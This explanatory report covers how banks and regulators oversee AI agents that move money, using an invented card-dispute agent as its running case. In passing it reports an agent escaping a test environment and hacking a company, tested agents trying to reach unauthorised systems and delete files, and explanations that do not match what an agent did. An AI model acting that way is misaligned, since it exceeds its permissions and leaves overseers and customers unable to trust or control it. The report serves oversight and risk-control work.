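# Overseeing AI systems that take actions in organisations, with financial services as the main case

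## What changes when an AI system acts rather than only writes?

Organisations use AI systems to sort cases, recommend decisions and, increasingly, carry them out by paying a refund, declining a loan or blocking an account. An acting system is an AI system whose output changes an organisation's records, money or treatment of people, whether or not a person approves it first. Oversight of acting systems covers what they may do, how the organisation tests and monitors them, what records it keeps, how it stops them, and who is responsible when they do harm. Finance has old and detailed rules on these matters because banks and brokers were delegating decisions and trading by computer long before language models existed. Insurers and public-benefit offices face much the same problems whenever a system makes a decision about a person.

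In an invented example, a bank uses an AI system, the dispute agent, to settle disputes over card payments. It settles 20,000 a day, decides 2% of them wrongly and pays refunds averaging £60.

One customer disputes a £60 charge from an online shop because she does not recognise it. The dispute agent reads her claim, writes a summary, classifies the claim as probable fraud and recommends a refund. It then sends instructions to the payment system, which credits £60 to her account, and to the card system, which blocks her card. All this takes a few seconds. But the charge was genuine, because her son had bought a game. The bank has now paid out £60 it did not owe, and the customer will find out that her card is blocked when a ticket machine declines it.

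How much the mistake matters depends on where the process stops. A system that stops at the summary is writing, one that stops at the label is classifying, and one that stops at the proposed refund is recommending. A system that pays and blocks is acting after approval if a reviewer (an employee who checks its cases) must agree first, and acting alone if nobody has to agree. Practitioners call approval beforehand "human-in-the-loop" oversight, and watching with the power to intervene "human-on-the-loop" oversight.

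| Level | When harm can occur | Can the bank undo it? | How far one fault reaches | Who sees the output first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | When someone relies on the text | Yes, by correcting the text before anyone uses it | Cases where employees trust the text | An employee |
| Classifying | When a person or program uses the label | Yes, until something follows from the label | Every case that gets the same wrong label | An employee or another program |
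| Recommending | When an employee follows the advice | Yes, until the employee acts | Cases where employees follow the advice | The employee who decides |
| Acting after approval | Straight after approval | Only by reversing a finished action | Cases that reviewers approve | The reviewer |
| Acting alone | Within seconds | Only by reversing a finished action | Every affected case until someone notices | Another program, then the customer |

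A wrong summary does no harm until somebody believes it, so an employee who reads it carefully can prevent all of the harm. When an agent acts alone, employees can't check its work before it takes effect, and reading it only lets them find out what has already happened.

Whether the bank can undo a mistake depends on the action as well as the level. It can try to recover the £60 if the customer has not spent it. It can unblock her card in a moment, but she will still have missed her train. When a firm calls an action reversible, it may mean only that it can restore its own record, which may not undo the customer's loss.

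Software differs most from staff in how many cases a single fault can affect. At a 2% error rate, the dispute agent gets 400 cases wrong each day. If the sums in those cases average £60, about £24,000 a day ends up with the wrong party. Five hundred clerks who each handled 40 disputes a day at the same error rate would get just as many wrong, but they would make different mistakes, and one clerk's misunderstanding could affect at most 40 customers a day. Because the agent is a single system, one fault can affect many more. If an update made it misread the order numbers of a retailer that accounts for 100 of the day's disputes, all 100 could go wrong in the same direction, while the overall error rate would rise only from 2% to about 2.5%.

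A system that recommends actions differs little from one that acts after approval. An employee who agrees to a refund either pays it themselves or clicks to have the system pay it. Both arrangements depend on a person's judgement. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, a legal study of British and EU regulation, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) see a clear risk that people will at some point stop exercising that judgement and "just rubber-stamp" what the system suggests. If every recommendation goes through, the effect on customers is the same as if the system acted alone.

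### When a label is already an action

A system's level also depends on what the firm has connected to its output. Suppose the bank's card system contains an old rule that blocks any card with a "probable fraud" label. The dispute agent then blocks the card at its second step, when it classifies the claim. If the bank took away the agent's own ability to block cards, the customer's card would still be blocked. The team that built the classifier could truthfully describe it as a tool that only sorts claims.

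A simple test is whether a classifier's label changes anything for the customer when nobody touches the case afterwards. If it does, the classifier is an acting system, however it is described, and needs the controls of one. Courts face the same question when someone challenges a score that a lender followed automatically.

Classifiers of this kind are common in finance. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, reports that 57% of financial firms are at least piloting AI for fraud detection. Whether a firm's detector acts or only informs depends on the programs that use its output, and those may belong to another department. If the label "probable fraud" also stays on the customer's file, a program that sets credit limits may use it months later, after the bank has settled the £60.

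### Agents, tool calls and permissions

An agent is an acting system that chooses its own sequence of steps towards a goal and carries them out through software tools. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, draft guidance published in June 2026 by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, similarly defines agents as autonomous systems that can plan, reason and execute complex goals independently. An agent breaks the goal into smaller tasks, picks a tool for each, checks the results and revises its approach. The dispute agent might check the customer's past purchases on one claim, look up the delivery address and find that it matches her own, then skip all these steps on the next claim.

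Reed and colleagues describe this as a split between two kinds of autonomy, in which the human user keeps control of the goal and the agent gets control of the solution. Control of the solution is what distinguishes an agent from older automation. A standing order, which banks have used for decades, also moves money without anyone's approval, but a programmer fixed its steps in advance, so a tester can check all of them. With an agent, a tester can only check a sample of the paths it might take.

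A language model produces text, which cannot move money by itself. An agent acts by making tool calls, each of which is a single request to another program, such as "issue refund" or "read customer file". Most of what an organisation has to control passes through these requests.

A permission is a technical right to read particular data or perform a particular action. The organisation grants it to the agent and enforces it outside the agent. If the bank only instructs the dispute agent never to refund more than £200, the model may misinterpret the instruction. The bank can instead have the payment system reject every refund request above £200, so that the limit holds however the model interprets its instructions.

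An agent often involves two organisations, the provider that built it and the deployer that uses it in its own work. The EU's AI Act uses the words in roughly this way, although some lawyers, including Reed and colleagues, reserve "deployer" for intermediary firms that adapt a model to a particular use. The split is normal in finance, where 63% of the firms in the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey run internal workflows on outside models. A bank using an outside provider's agent therefore knows what the agent is for and which systems it can reach, while the provider knows more about how the model tends to fail.

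### Why a simple agent can be riskier than a sophisticated model

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, would have its examiners consider the possible consequences of an AI system's failure, how much agency the bank has handed over and how closely people oversee the system before they consider its technical sophistication. The OCC's November 2026 framework for examiners, *Super Intelligence* (the agency's new term for AI), compares a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions with a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafting. It concludes that the simple agent could present the greater risk.

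Suppose the bank replaced its disputes agent with a few lines of code that refund any claim the shop has not contested within ten days. Anyone could check the logic. But if the connection that carries the shops' replies failed for an hour, every claim that came up for decision would look uncontested, and the code would pay them all. At the bank's usual volume, that means about 830 claims and £50,000, some of which the bank owed anyway. If a far more capable model that only writes drafts misread the same claims, it would put 830 bad drafts on employees' screens.

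The Dubai Financial Services Authority (DFSA), which came to the subject through cyber security, also emphasises access. Its chief executive writes in *Frontier and agentic AI* that the implications of agents depend on what they can access and how well the surrounding controls work, as well as on what the model can do.

Sophistication still matters, though, because the OCC's comparison holds only if the drafting model can do nothing but draft, and capable agents have got past their restrictions. *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (Reuters, in The Express Tribune, 2026) reported that in July an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled testing environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The more capable a system is, the less safely a firm can assume that the permissions it has granted cover everything the system can do.

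### Why reading the output is not enough

The bank could hire people to read everything the dispute agent writes. At five minutes a case, reading 20,000 cases a day would take nearly 1,700 hours, or more than 200 full-time reviewers. Refunds would still go out before anyone had read the cases, unless the agent waited for the reviewers. In its draft, the FSB considered it impractical to monitor agents' decisions in real time as their use grows, TechInformed (2026) reported. Firms seem to worry more than regulators about losing human oversight. In the Cambridge survey, 55% of financial firms named it as a leading risk, against 42% of regulators.

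Errors also build up along a chain of steps. If the dispute agent makes a mistake at one step in 250, and each case has five steps, the share of cases with at least one mistake is 1 − 0.996⁵, or about 2%, which is the agent's error rate. But in its draft, the FSB envisaged agents that take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal. Over 200 steps, the same rate of mistakes would affect 1 − 0.996²⁰⁰, or about 55%, of cases. This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and never corrected. The second assumption is pessimistic, because agents look at intermediate results and can correct themselves. If a mistake isn't corrected, however, the agent treats it as fact in later steps. In the customer's case, the wrong label led to the refund and then to the block, both of which would have been sensible if the fraud had happened.

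Someone who checks only what an agent writes may also miss mistakes in what it does. If the payment system is slow to reply, for example, the dispute agent might send its £60 refund request again, so that the customer receives £120. Her letter would still give the figure as £60, and someone checking it would find a clear, courteous text with the correct amount, because the mistake is in the tool calls. Asking the agent what it did and why is a poor substitute for checking those calls, since a language model will produce a plausible explanation on request and, as Reed and colleagues note, that explanation need not have any connection with the truth.

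An agent may also work through databases, payment networks and other agents, and TechInformed reported the FSB's concern that a malfunction could spread along those links. For example, if the customer's blocked card also pays for her car insurance, the payment fails and the insurer's software sends a cancellation notice that nobody at the bank reads.

The FSB wants firms to recognise that AI agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways, according to The Express Tribune. In its June draft, the FSB had suggested that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees", but it dropped the phrase from its final guidance in October. Banks manage thousands of employees without reading every letter they write. A clerk whose manager asks for fewer open disputes knows not to pay every doubtful claim. An agent with the same target might pay them all, and each refund,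 read on its own, could look like reasonable generosity.

Reed and colleagues go further and argue that retrospective oversight by regulators becomes ineffective for managing risk. Applied to a bank's own checks, that claim is about right for the blocked card, but it seems too strong for a £60 overpayment, which the bank can find in a sample the next morning and absorb.

### How many financial firms use agents

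The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 352 financial firms (203 fintechs and 149 traditional institutions), 146 AI vendors, and 130 central banks and other regulators between October 2025 and January 2026. Of the financial firms, 52% were using agents, either in pilots (29%) or more widely (23%). The combined figure was 57% for fintechs, 45% for traditional institutions and 28% for regulators.

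The 45% figure is the better guide for an ordinary bank or insurer, because fintechs made up more than half of the sample. Even that may have been too high when the survey was taken, because firms volunteered and assessed themselves, and those keen on AI had more reason to answer. The Centre also cautions that small firms were over-represented, but that should, if anything, have lowered the figure, since 57% of firms with 50 or more employees reported using agents, against 47% of smaller ones. The answers are now almost a year old, so current use may be higher.

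Other accounts of adoption are more cautious. In its spring 2026 risk report, the OCC found that banks were exploring agents but described adoption as measured, according to GRC Report's *OCC Sees Strong Banks but Growing Pressure From Cyber Threats, CRE Risk*. In *An agentic bank?*, an article for the trade publication Risk.net, Alexander and Xiao (2026) advise taking claims of adoption "with a pinch of salt", partly because the industry has no clear definition of what it is counting. One firm may count a chatbot that looks up balances, while another counts only systems that move money. The 52% also combines agents that wait for approval with agents that act alone, which is the difference that matters to a customer with a blocked card. Better official numbers may take time because most of the regulators in the Cambridge survey do not yet collect data on AI adoption.

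## Which financial rules cover AI systems that act?

Regulators have had to decide which of their rules cover agents before collecting much data on how agents behave. Many rules apply however a bank does its work. A British bank, for example, must normally refund an unauthorised card payment by the end of the business day after the customer reports it, whether a clerk or the dispute agent handles her claim. That rule doesn't specify how the bank should test, limit and monitor the system that pays her. Banks' most developed method for doing so is model risk management, which they built up for statistical models long before they had agents.

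### Model risk management in 2011

The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued *Guidance on Model Risk Management* in April 2011. Bankers know it as SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's number for it. The guidance defines a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into "quantitative estimates". A program that reads a card claim and estimates an 83% chance of fraud is a model under this definition.

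According to the OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), a model can do harm if it contains errors or if a bank uses a sound model for the wrong purpose. For example, a fraud model built on claims about personal cards could be accurate for those cards but mislead a bank that applied it to company cards.

A bank that followed the guidance would begin by writing down what the fraud model was for. Its developers would test the model on ordinary and extreme claims to find where it became unreliable. Employees who had not built the model, and had no stake in its approval, would then validate it. They would examine the reasoning behind it, monitor it in use and compare its estimates with actual outcomes. The bank would keep the model on an inventory and review it at least once a year. The bank would still need to do all this if it bought the model from a vendor.

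The regulators' guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning criticism by informed people who can get a model changed. Critics need a reason to find faults, the skill to find them and enough standing to make the bank act. According to the OCC text, the people who use a model make poor critics because they seldom question results that favour them. A disputes manager with a target for closing cases is unlikely to complain about a system that closes them quickly.

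Much of this applies to agents too, but the regulators wrote with a human reader in mind. In the 2011 text, the last component of a model turns its estimates into "useful business information", and banks should make their reports clear to decision makers who may not share the modellers' background. Some banks were already using scores to decline loan applications automatically, so even then a person didn't always read the output. An agent may also act without producing an estimate. The dispute agent reads a letter, concludes that the customer is telling the truth and sends her £60, which may leave a validator with no number to compare with the outcome.

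In a footnote to the 2011 guidance, the regulators said that banks should also apply "a rigorous control process" to approaches that are too qualitative to meet the definition. They did not describe that process.

### The April 2026 replacement

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, has the same text as the guidance in OCC Bulletin 2026-13. It keeps effective challenge and the three parts of validation but is looser in many other respects. The 2011 guidance covered every bank that the Federal Reserve and the OCC supervised, with allowances for size, whereas the agencies expect the new guidance to be relevant mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The new guidance also drops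 the annual review, and how often a bank validates a model now depends on factors such as the model's purpose and how often it changes.

The agencies also narrowed the definition of a model, which must now be a "complex" quantitative method. The guidance excludes simple arithmetic and fixed-rule software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. A separate footnote excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, on the ground that both are "novel and rapidly evolving".

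An American bank's disputes department could automate refunds with a statistical fraud model whose score triggers the payment, with the fixed rule that pays uncontested claims after ten days, or with the dispute agent. The guidance covers only the statistical model, although any of the three could make the same mistaken refund.

Agents are still governed, even though the guidance leaves them out. The same footnote says that banks' own risk management and governance practices should guide the controls they put on any tool the guidance does not cover. Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm that advises banks, takes this to mean that generative and agentic systems remain subject to the expectations that apply to banks in general. That reading seems right. But the instruction is softer than its 2011 counterpart, because it leaves each bank to decide which controls are appropriate, whereas the older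 footnote called for rigour.

The guidance has little legal force even for the models it covers. The agencies state that it sets no enforceable standards and that they will not criticise a bank for not following it. They can still act against a bank that breaks the law or manages model risk so poorly that it amounts to an unsafe or unsound practice. A bank could therefore ignore the guidance without penalty as long as nothing went badly wrong.

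Neither the 2011 nor the 2026 definition of model risk centres on harm to customers. The 2011 text defined model risk as the potential for "adverse consequences", and its examples were financial loss, poor business decisions and damage to the bank's reputation. The 2026 text refers to adverse *financial* consequences. If the dispute agent wrongly blocks a thousand cards but the bank loses no money, the error is a problem under consumer law but a much smaller one under model risk management.

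The agencies planned further work on AI agents, which the guidance excludes. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, said they would publish a request for information "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. A July briefing from the consultancy CRA, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), still described the request as planned.

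### The OCC's framework for examiners

In November the OCC issued the framework for examiners, Bulletin 2026-54, without the Federal Reserve or the FDIC. It guides only the OCC's examiners. Its opening footnote refers them to the April guidance for AI that is neither generative nor agentic, and describes the new framework as more applicable to generative or agentic AI. Together, the two documents cover most of the AI a national bank might run.

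The OCC uses "super intelligence" to mean everything that US law previously called artificial intelligence, together with the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The term comes from Executive Order 14434 of autumn 2026. It may confuse readers who know "superintelligence" as AI that far surpasses people, because it can include a modest program that sorts card claims. The change of name adds no duties and doesn't indicate how capable a particular system is.

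The framework has sixteen components, which the OCC groups under six pillars. Two of them, human controls and cybersecurity, sit under two pillars each.

| Pillar | What examiners consider | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which actions the system may take | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | What follows if an output or action is unfit for its purpose | Risk classification and criticality assessment |
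| Control | What could prevent unauthorised, inappropriate or unsafe actions | Human controls (approval beforehand or active monitoring); cybersecurity; model risk management; compliance; data governance; privacy |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable for its use | Governance and accountability; human controls; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency |
| Resilience | Whether the bank can detect, contain and recover from a failure while critical work continues | Operational resilience; cybersecurity |
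| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls still work | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge |

Model risk management, the whole subject of the 2011 guidance, is now one of sixteen components. Its principles "may be instructive" for agents, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), but a bank may need to adapt them for systems that behave differently from one run to the next or that a vendor keeps updating. An annual check on the dispute agent would be of little use if the provider replaced the underlying model every two months.

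The framework differs most from the older guidance in how it treats purpose. For a statistical model, a statement of purpose describes what the model estimates. For an agent, according to Morrison Foerster's summary, a bank may record what the system is and is not designed to do, who or what may start it, which data and systems it may use, which actions it could take, and when a person should review or suspend it. The dispute agent's record might allow refunds on personal cards up to £200 and rule out any change to a customer's credit limit. An examiner could compare this record with the permissions the bank had granted.

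Other components also concern the actions of AI systems. Under cybersecurity, a bank may count the breadth of an agent's permissions and tools as part of the "attack surface", the openings through which an intruder could do damage. Under performance monitoring, it may check average results and also look for rare events that cause serious harm, such as a cluster of failures at one retailer. Under resilience, the OCC considers other people's agents that reach the bank through its ordinary channels, such as a customer's AI assistant filing a dispute for her.

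Morrison Foerster report that the OCC's framework sets no supervisory expectations or enforceable requirements for banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) adds that the OCC does not expect banks to use the document even to assess themselves. Under the framework, examiners should look for AI's contribution to familiar risks, such as credit, compliance and operational risk, rather than treat AI as a separate category of risk. Banks do not need to define a separate appetite for AI risk.

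A disclaimer of this kind probably changes less than it appears to. The law firm points out that the framework gives banks insight into what examiners may consider. Banks therefore have good reason to prepare for it. The disclaimer would matter most if a bank and an examiner disagreed. If an examiner found that the dispute agent had no written limits, they could not cite the framework as a rule the bank had broken. They would have to show that the bank had broken some other law or engaged in an unsafe practice.

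### The Financial Stability Board's twelve practices

The FSB published the final version of its sound practices on 15 October 2026. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists all twelve, and they cover the same twelve subjects, in the same order, as the June draft. Four concern the organisation as a whole:

1. strategic direction and oversight by senior leaders
2. governance and accountability
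3. AI risk management, with documentation and records of AI use
4. the ability to adapt as the technology changes

The other eight concern each use of AI, from its selection to its daily running:

5. assessment of the use's risks and importance
6. selection of the technology
7. data governance
8. explainability and transparency
9. performance testing and monitoring
10. human oversight
11. cyber security
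12. management of outside providers

The FSB's decisions create no legal rights or obligations. In the June text, the FSB called the practices a "menu" and said it did not intend to set an international standard. A small insurer that uses AI only to summarise documents might reasonably adopt a few of them, while a large bank that uses agents in its payment system would need stronger versions of most. National rules still apply to both. The practices may influence national regulators more than their non-binding status suggests, because the FSB's members are the authorities that write and enforce those rules.

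The final version gives agents more attention than the draft did. According to The Express Tribune, the FSB now wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, and to oversee agents more intensively where the risk is higher. The FSB said it made the changes because of responses to the draft, firms' growing interest in agents and the distinct controls that agents need. DIGIT reports that it also added material on documentation, transparency and outside providers. The FSB leaves the figures used in triggers to each firm. For the dispute agent, a firm might require approval for any refund above £200 or for a third claim from the same customer in a month.

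A case study in DIGIT shows why a bank might want more than general principles. Testers at a large life insurer manipulated AI agents into trying to access systems they weren't authorised to use, and one agent tried to delete data files. One firm's experience can't show how common the problem is, but a validator who only compared estimates with outcomes, as the 2011 guidance describes, would have had no reason to look for this behaviour.

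### Brokers, Britain, Singapore and the European Union

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms, addressed AI agents before the bank regulators did. Its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report*, published in December 2025, warns that agents may act without human approval, go beyond what the user intended and take so many steps that a firm struggles to reconstruct what happened. FINRA suggests that firms consider monitoring what agents can access, tracking their actions and deciding where a person should step in. The report creates no new requirements, but FINRA's existing rules, including its rule that a firm must supervise its business, apply to brokers whatever technology they use.

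In Britain the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' financial soundness, set out its expectations on model risk in supervisory statement SS1/23. They took effect in May 2024 and apply to banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. The statement does not mention agents, but it fits them better than the American guidance does because its definition of a model includes methods with qualitative output, which could include a decision to refund. The PRA also wants banks to consider similar controls for complex rule-based programs that have a material bearing on business decisions, whereas the American agencies now leave such programs out of their guidance. The ten-day refund rule might still fall outside the PRA's expectations because it is so simple.

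The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British firms treat customers, relies on its existing rules. The main one is the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. It applies in the same way whether a bank uses an AI agent or human staff. A separate regime makes named senior managers accountable for their areas. To help firms apply these rules, the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) collects examples of good and poor practice from its supervision, its dealings with industry and its AI Lab, where firms can test systems. The FCA published it in October and updated it on 1 December.

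In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed more specific guidelines on AI risk management, which cover all financial institutions and expressly include generative AI and agents. Firms would list their uses of AI and rate each one by its impact, its complexity and how far the firm relies on it. Reliance is the factor that distinguishes an agent from a drafting tool. MAS guidelines are not law, and departing from them is not an offence, but MAS considers how well a firm follows them when it assesses that firm's risk.

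The EU's AI Act is the only law in this group written specifically for AI. It places the heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses, which in finance means assessing people's creditworthiness and assessing or pricing risk in life and health insurance. For most companies, the maximum fine for breaching those duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act defines an AI system partly by its "varying levels of autonomy", but it has no category for agents and classifies systems as high-risk mainly by their purpose. An AI system that scores loan applicants for a human lender is therefore high-risk, while the dispute agent, which moves money and blocks cards without human supervision, probably isn't. The Act also exempts financial fraud detection from the high-risk category for credit assessment.

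The high-risk duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU deferred them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including credit and insurance, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. The duties will therefore not apply to a European lender's scoring system until December 2027, but data-protection and consumer-credit law already do.

| Text | Legal force | Does it name agents? | Would it cover the dispute agent? |
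|---|---|---|---|
| US model risk guidance, April 2026 (Federal Reserve and others) | Guidance, not enforceable | Yes, to exclude them | No |
| Examiner framework, November 2026 (OCC) | Resource for examiners, with no expectations for banks | Yes | Yes, at a national bank |
| Sound practices, October 2026 (FSB) | Voluntary | Yes | Yes |
| FINRA oversight report, December 2025 | No new duties, though existing rules bind brokers | Yes | Only if a broker used it |
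| PRA statement SS1/23, in effect since May 2024 | Supervisory expectations | No | Probably, at larger banks |
| FCA Consumer Duty | Binding rules | No | Yes, for retail customers |
| MAS guidelines, proposed November 2025 | Guidelines that MAS weighs when it assesses a firm | Yes | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Binding law with fines | No | Probably not as high-risk |

Across the table, the texts that name agents do not bind banks, and the texts that bind banks do not name agents.

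### Do agents need rules of their own?

Many regulators and firms are content with that pattern. They think the law should set what a bank owes its customers and how soundly it must run itself, and leave the choice of technology to the bank. Newsroom America reports that the OCC describes its approach as technology-neutral, and the FSB noted in June that it and other standard-setting bodies emphasise the same approach. Using an agent doesn't release a bank from any duty. If the dispute agent refuses a valid claim, the bank has broken the same rule as if a careless clerk had refused it, and the customer has the same right to her money.

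Recent history supports the claim that specific rules date quickly. The FSB's term "synthetic employees" lasted four months. If a national regulator had copied it into a binding rule over the summer, banks might have spent the autumn complying with outdated wording. The OCC calls its framework a "living document" and intends to update it regularly, which is easy with a resource for examiners but slow with a regulation. The 2011 guidance, which named no particular technology, lasted fifteen years.

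Those who want rules for agents can answer that the 2011 guidance was less neutral than it looked, because its definition favoured one kind of technology without naming it. The guidance was designed for methods that turn data into numbers, which worked as long as banks' most important automated systems did that. When systems arrived that could read letters and make payments, the agencies excluded them, citing their novelty, rather than extending the old principles to cover them.

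Their main complaint is that agents fall outside the categories that banks know how to control. The dispute agent is not a model under the American guidance, an employee whom the bank can train, discipline or dismiss, or a program with fixed steps that a tester could check one by one. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article on the April guidance, argues that the agencies have left bankers to resolve many of the concerns about agentic AI themselves. It cites a finding by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, while standard insurance policies leave significant gaps in cover. The growth figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because hardly anyone used generative AI in 2021, so almost any later number of lawsuits would be a huge percentage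 increase. The insurance gaps matter more, because a bank that cannot insure against an agent's mistakes has to pay for them itself.

Defenders of general rules reply that bankers are the right people to settle these questions. Part of their argument is Sullivan & Cromwell's point that excluded systems are not exempt. They also argue that no regulator could sensibly set one refund limit for every bank. A £200 limit might be cautious at a bank that settles 20,000 disputes a day but reckless at one that has just started using its agent.

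That reply is convincing about numbers but less so about controls. A bank may know that it must manage an agent safely but not know whether its examiner will let it check a sample of the agent's actions afterwards instead of approving actions beforehand. Fifteen years of shared practice settled many such questions for statistical models. With agents, a bank may learn the answer only after a failure, when the regulator decides whether its controls were unsafe. Large banks can pay lawyers and consultants to estimate what the regulator will accept. A small bank that buys its agent from a vendor is less able to judge what it has bought, and the April guidance will usually not apply to it.

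Critics therefore seem to overstate the legal gap, although the practical gap seems wider than defenders acknowledge. No one has yet shown that either approach prevents more failures than the other. The OCC's framework is a month old, the FSB's final practices are less than two months old, and the EU has not begun to apply its high-risk duties.

Regulators might resolve some of the disagreement by basing duties on what a system can do, whatever technology it uses. They could require a bank to list every program that can move a customer's money or block their account without a person's approval, to limit what each one may do, and to be able to stop it. This requirement would cover the dispute agent, the statistical model and the ten-day refund rule, and it would still apply to new kinds of AI. Parts of it have precedents. The OCC lets banks classify uses by their consequences and by how much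 agency they hand over, and the PRA considers some rule-based programs as well as models. But a requirement this broad would also cover standing orders and payroll software, which banks have run safely for decades. Regulators would have to exempt programs whose every step a tester can check, and that would also exempt the ten-day refund rule, which could pay out £50,000 during an hour's fault.

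## How does a firm decide what the system may do on its own?

Whatever regulators eventually require, a bank has to decide for itself how much its agent may do before anyone checks. A careful bank first writes down what the agent is for and what it must never do. It enters the agent in an inventory under a named owner and assigns it a risk tier, which reflects the harm a failure could do and determines the controls the agent needs. The bank then grants permissions, tests the agent, releases it in stages and reassesses it after each material change. The order matters because a bank that grants broad permissions first, to get a pilot running quickly, may end up writing a statement of purpose to fit whatever the agent can already reach.

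### Purpose, forbidden uses and a named owner

A useful statement of purpose is specific enough to show when an agent has gone too far, which "Settle card disputes efficiently" would not be. For a dispute agent, it would say that the agent starts work only when a customer files a claim and may refund up to £100 to the card used for the payment. It would also forbid particular uses, such as closing an account or chasing a customer for a debt.

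Those prohibitions are mainly for colleagues who might want to use the agent for other work. Suppose the collections department sees that the agent writes clear letters and asks to use it for overdue loans. The software would barely change, but a mistaken letter could now frighten someone into paying money they don't owe. If the bank has forbidden this use in writing, the department has to ask for a new assessment first. The bank also needs permissions, because a written prohibition doesn't restrain the agent itself.

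The inventory records what the bank is running. Morrison Foerster explain that, under the OCC's framework, a bank may link each agent's boundaries to its owner, origin, autonomy, monitoring and continuity arrangements. The dispute agent's entry would name the model's provider and version, and describe how the bank would settle disputes without the agent. It should also list every program that acts on the agent's labels. Compiling that list would have uncovered the old rule that blocks any card with a "probable fraud" label.

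The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures AI agents, proposed some more measurable entries to the FSB. They include the outside parties an agent can reach, the systems and providers it depends on, and the time the firm would need to detect, contain and reverse the agent's mistakes. Insurers naturally prefer risks they can quantify, but a claim such as "we can reverse a wrong refund within four hours" can also be tested, unlike a rating of "moderate risk".

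The owner should be someone who answers for the results and has the authority to switch the agent off. For the dispute agent, that is probably the head of card disputes rather than the engineer who built it. Somebody else should judge whether the agent has passed its tests, to preserve effective challenge.

Many banks' inventories were not in good order a year ago. In October 2025 the consultancy Oliver Wyman (2025) brought together heads of model risk management from ten banks and building societies, and reported that early experiments with AI had exposed structural gaps in how firms classify, list, monitor and validate their systems. The sample is small, and both the consultancy and the heads of department stand to gain if banks spend more on the problem, but the gaps are plausible. The dispute agent, for example, consists of a fraud classifier, a rented language model, a page of instructions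 and connections to the payment and card systems. A traditional model inventory would include the classifier and perhaps the language model, but it would probably leave out the connections, through which money leaves the bank.

### Assigning a risk tier

Morrison Foerster list the factors a bank might use to classify an agent under the OCC's framework. Six of them do most of the work for an agent that deals with customers:

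- **Consequence** is the harm one failure does, multiplied by the number of people it could reach.
- **Reversibility** depends on whether the bank can restore the customer's position as well as its own records.
- **Autonomy** is how much the system settles before a person looks.
- **Sensitivity of data** is easy to underrate, because a card statement can reveal a visit to a clinic or a donation to a church.
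- **Breadth of permissions** covers everything the agent could do, including things it has never done.
- **Dependence on other systems** includes the programs that feed the agent and the programs that act on its output.

The bank could use the same language model to draft replies to customers, recommend refunds or pay refunds of up to £100, and these uses would belong in different tiers.

| Factor | Drafts replies | Recommends refunds | Pays refunds up to £100 |
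|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence | A misleading letter, if an employee sends it | A wrong refund or refusal, if an employee agrees | Wrong payments, possibly hundreds a day |
| Reversibility | Complete until an employee sends the letter | Complete until an employee acts | Partial, because the customer may have spent the money |
| Autonomy | None over the outcome | Little, if employees really decide | Full within the limit |
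| Sensitivity of data | Card payments and the customer's letter | The same | The same |
| Breadth of permissions | Read the claim, save a draft | Read the claim and past payments, save a recommendation | The same, and request refunds |
| Dependence on other systems | Letter templates | The employees' case queue | The payment system and the feed of shops' replies |
| Tier | Low, with strict privacy controls | Medium | High |

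The £100 limit makes the paying version look safer than it is. It caps what the bank can lose on one claim, but a customer can still lose £3,000 if the agent refuses a valid claim for that amount. The payment system cannot stop a refusal, because no payment is involved. If the bank wants the agent only to pay small claims, it must also prevent the agent from closing any claim it has not paid, and have those claims passed to employees.

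Banks often turn factors like these into scores, and the way they combine the scores can hide a serious risk. On a risk scale from 1 to 3, an agent that can close customers' accounts by itself might score 3 for consequence, reversibility and autonomy, but 1 for each of the other factors because it reads little data, has one permission and connects to one system. The average is 2, or "medium", even though the agent could leave someone unable to pay the rent. A safer method is to use the consequence score to set the agent's minimum tier, and the other factors only to raise it.

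Banks can also put systems in too high a risk class. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a June meeting of outside experts whom the Bank consults. Members noted that generative AI often falls into the high-risk class under SS1/23, which may make it hard to apply proportionate controls. If the version that drafts letters and the version that makes payments are both in the top tier, the bank's validators may spend as long checking the first as the second. A workshop of the group suggested allowing for mitigating factors, supported by strong governance and clearly defined boundaries.

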